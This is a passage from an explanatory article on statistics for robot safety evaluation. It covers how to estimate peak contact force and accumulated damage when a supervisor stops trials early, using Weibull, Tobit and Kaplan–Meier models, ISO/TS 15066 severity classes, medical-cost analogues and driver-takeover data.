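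The Weibull distribution relaxes this assumption with a second parameter, which lets a contact become more likely to peak as its force rises. *A Weibull maximum likelihood estimation example*, from the US standards institute NIST, fits a Weibull to 20 units, 10 of which had not failed when the test ended at 500 hours. The Weibull fit to the ten contacts gives a mean of about 60 N. The Weibull fits better than the exponential (p ≈ 0.02 on a likelihood-ratio test), though the p-value is only a rough guide with ten contacts.

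UCLA's *tobit analysis* describes a Tobit model as a regression for outcomes with a ceiling or a floor, where a value recorded at the ceiling might really be higher. Here, each stopped contact has its own ceiling, the force at which the supervisor stopped it. The fitted mean is about 59 N. The model assumes that the peaks follow a bell curve and vary equally widely under all conditions. Equal spread is doubtful if fast movements produce more variable contacts than slow ones, and Arabmazar (1981), in *Robustness of the Tobit Estimators to Heteroskedasticity and Non-Normality*, showed that unequal spread makes the estimates wrong even in very large samples. A bell curve also allows negative forces, which are impossible, so analysts often fit the logarithm of the force instead.

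| Treatment of the four stopped contacts | Mean peak force | What it assumes about their true peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings taken as final | 48 N | No higher than the reading |
| Dropped | 50 N | Like those of the six completed contacts |
| Tobit | 59 N | Bell curve |
| Weibull | 60 N | Contacts grow likelier to peak as force rises |
| Kaplan–Meier curve on the force scale | 64 N | No specific shape, but never above 100 N |
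| Exponential | 80 N | Another 80 N on average, from any level |

The last four rows all assume independent censoring on the force scale. A supervisor who stops the trial because the force is climbing unusually fast violates this assumption, and the true mean could then be higher than any figure in the table.

The data alone give a lower limit of 48 N for the mean but no upper limit, unlike the completion range for a failure rate, which cannot go above 100%. An upper limit has to come from the machine's physical limits. If the gripper cannot squeeze harder than 150 N, the mean is at most (300 + 4 × 150)/10, or 90 N.

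### Severity in ordered classes

The same force can be harmless on a thigh and dangerous on a temple, so a mean force is often not what the evaluator needs. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) attributes the severity of an injury to the interaction between the robot's motion, the human tissue and the conditions of contact. Besides force, an evaluator can measure pressure, compression, transferred energy and acceleration, and compare each with a limit for the situation.

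The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets such limits on force and pressure for each region of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of where the limits come from, describes newer experiments that measure the onset of pain separately from the most pain a person will tolerate. These two thresholds could mark the boundaries between classes such as "painless", "painful" and "intolerable". The review also notes that a gripper, a tool or a sharp object can reduce the contact area and so lower the safe force. A 50 N push from a padded arm and a 50 N push from the scissors it is holding would therefore fall into different classes.

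Grouping contact forces into classes makes some stopped contacts fully informative about whether a boundary was crossed. Suppose the boundaries for the ten contacts are 45 N and 75 N. The contacts stopped at 50 and 60 N had already crossed the lower boundary, so only those stopped at 30 and 40 N are in doubt. Three completed contacts also exceeded 45 N, so between 5 and 7 of the ten would have done so without the supervisor. This range requires no model. The range for the upper boundary is wider, from 1 to 5, because only the 100 N contact is known to have crossed it and any of the four stopped contacts might have done so without the supervisor.

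An analyst can fit an ordered regression to study how severity depends on a factor such as the robot's speed, entering each stopped contact as "this class or worse". The usual version doesn't assume how far apart the classes are, but it does assume that a given increase in speed multiplies the odds of crossing each boundary between classes by the same factor. That assumption may be wrong if higher speed turns light bumps into painful ones but rarely causes intolerable ones.

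When a robot ends a contact by itself, the measured peak force is final, because the robot's reaction would still operate without a supervisor. *SafePR* (2025) reports 72 collision and clamping tests on a parallel robot, in which several legs move one platform. The robot detects each contact and reacts to it. The paper compares the largest force in each test with the ISO/TS 15066 limits for various body regions, and all the forces were within the limits it shows.

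### Damage that builds up over time

Some kinds of harm accumulate. A gripper that drags across a table leaves a longer scratch the longer it continues, and a trapped finger is injured more the longer the pressure lasts. A Kaplan–Meier curve that uses scratch length in place of time, and treats the scratches that somebody cut short as censored, gives wrong estimates even if the stops had nothing to do with the scratching.

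Suppose a robot makes 80 scratches. Half grow at 1 mm per second and half at 10 mm per second, and in each group half last 2 seconds and half last 4. Without interruption, the final lengths would be 2, 4, 20 and 40 mm, with 20 scratches of each and a mean of 16.5 mm. At second 3 an unreliable network link halts half of the 40 scratches still in progress, 10 slow ones at 3 mm and 10 fast ones at 30 mm. The link is as likely to stop a slow scratch as a fast one, so the censoring is independent on the time scale.

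The Kaplan–Meier estimate is biased on the length scale. The 10 slow scratches stopped at 3 mm would all have ended at 4 mm, but the method spreads their weight over all 50 scratches known to be longer than 3 mm, and 40 of those are fast. The resulting curve has a mean of 19.1 mm, which is 16% too high.

Medical statisticians met this problem when estimating the cost of treating patients whose follow-up ended early. Etzioni, Feuer and colleagues (1999), in *On the use of survival analysis techniques to estimate medical care costs*, simulated 1,000 patients, half of whom cost $1 a month and half $10, with censoring that was independent of survival. The Kaplan–Meier curve was very accurate for survival time but substantially too high for cost. With rates of $1 and $2 the bias was slight, so it grows as patients' spending rates differ more. Lin (2000), in *Linear regression analysis of censored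 medical costs*, explains that a patient's cost when observation ends is correlated with the cost at the end of treatment, even if the censoring is purely random, because patients who spend quickly have high costs at both points.

Comparisons between groups can also be biased. Etzioni and colleagues simulated two groups with the same distribution of total costs, in which one group spent twice as fast but survived half as long. A proportional hazards model on the cost scale should have given a hazard ratio of 1.0, but the average over 100 simulations was 1.2. The robot equivalent would be two control programs that do equal damage, one through short, violent contacts and the other through long, gentle ones.

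The remedy is to handle the censoring on the time scale and measure the damage separately. Half of the scratches that lasted beyond second 3 were cut short, so each of the 20 that went on to second 4 counts twice. That gives

$$\frac{20 \times 2 + 20 \times 20 + 2\,(10 \times 4 + 10 \times 40)}{80} = 16.5 \text{ mm},$$

which is the true mean. *Real-World Direct Medical Costs and Clinical Outcomes of Immunotherapy and Targeted Therapy* (2026), a study of patients with skin cancer, estimated its 24-month costs in this way, from the patients with complete records.

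This method ignores the scratches that the link cut short, including the damage they did before second 3. If the log records damage second by second, the evaluator can instead take the average damage added in each second among the scratches under observation, multiply it by the share still in progress, and sum the results. In Lin's simulations, splitting ten years into yearly intervals reduced the standard error by 7% to 17%. Chen, Bang and Hoch (2024), in *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, recommend the interval version whenever the cost history is available and warn against simply discarding incomplete records. In Lin's data on ovarian cancer, patients with the most advanced disease cost $4,527 more over five years than those with the least advanced. Using only the complete records would have given a difference of $736.

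This assumes that the stops are independent in time, as those caused by the link were. Suppose instead that a supervisor makes the 20 stops and picks the 20 fast scratches because they look worse. Every scratch that reaches second 4 is then slow, and the weighted mean is 7.5 mm, less than half the true value. Estimating fast and slow scratches separately would not help, because no fast scratch continues past second 3 to represent the others.

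Both problems may affect the ten contacts, because force rises faster against a stiff surface than a soft one. Differences in stiffness would make the models in the table overestimate the mean, and a supervisor who reacts to fast rises would make them underestimate it. Without a record of force over time, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

### Recording past the stop

Harm can also keep growing after the operator presses the stop button. If the force is rising at 100 N per second and the arm takes 0.2 seconds to halt, each of the four stopped contacts peaks 20 N above the reading at the button press. The mean force with the supervisor present is then 56 N instead of 48 N. A log that ends at the button press omits this increase.

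Cars provide the best evidence on this. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* presents a data set of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, recorded during everyday driving. All the cars had driver assistance that steers or controls speed while the driver watches the road. Each 20-second clip is centered on the moment the assistance switched off and combines road video with speed, pedal and steering signals and the distance to the car in front. Reviewers removed takeovers for turns, lane changes and traffic lights, which left 6,206.

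The median delay between a driver's first braking or steering and the handover was only 0.08 seconds. The researchers measured danger by the time to collision, which is the distance to the car in front divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 takeovers the car was still closing on the one ahead at the handover. In 78.5% of these, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

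This does not mean the drivers reacted badly. Without braking, a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second will be 15 metres behind a second later, and the time to collision will have fallen from 4 seconds to 3. The time to collision rises only when the car brakes harder than the one ahead by more than the closing speed squared divided by the gap, here 1.25 metres per second squared. Drivers need a moment to press that hard. But anyone judging these events from a log that ended at the handover would usually miss their most dangerous moment.

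Even the longer clips don't show how every conflict ended. The researchers also measured how long each of the 2,031 conflicts took to resolve, counting a conflict as resolved when the gap stopped closing or the time to collision returned to its earlier level for at least a second. They saw 1,021 resolve within five seconds, and 204 were unresolved at that limit. In 772 cases the sensors lost track of the car ahead, and in 34 the driver switched the assistance back on. Treating these 806 as independently censored gives a Kaplan–Meier estimate of 75.5% resolved within five seconds. The figure would be 50% if none of the 806 had resolved in that time and 90% if all of them had. The researchers acknowledge that losing track of the car ahead may be related to how the conflict developed. The car may have turned off the road, which would end the danger, or the radar may have failed.

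For robots, a fixed recording time after the stop would create the same kind of gap. A safer rule is to record until the arm is at rest and nothing is touching it. Both conditions matter because an arm that freezes in place may keep pressing on a clamped hand after it stops moving. The log should include the force at the moment the stop took effect, which is the censoring point for the robot on its own, and the highest force afterwards, which measures the harm that occurred.

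The 1.2 seconds should not be carried over to robots, because a driver who takes over still has to brake a heavy car in traffic, whereas an emergency stop on an arm acts through the machine's own brakes, often within a fraction of a second. Time to collision also measures danger, not injury, so the clips are little help in judging how severe a robot's contacts would be. Most of these takeovers were early stops if failure means a collision, and late stops only if it means something milder, such as coming within two seconds of the car ahead.

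The data set also doesn't show how often takeovers happen per hour of driving, because the clips cover only the seconds around each one. The researchers state that their observations do not establish how a conflict would have developed if the assistance had stayed on. Recording past the stop shows what happened under the human's control, so an evaluator who wants to know how severe an unsupervised failure would be still needs one of the models above, or a test with a mannequin in place of the person.
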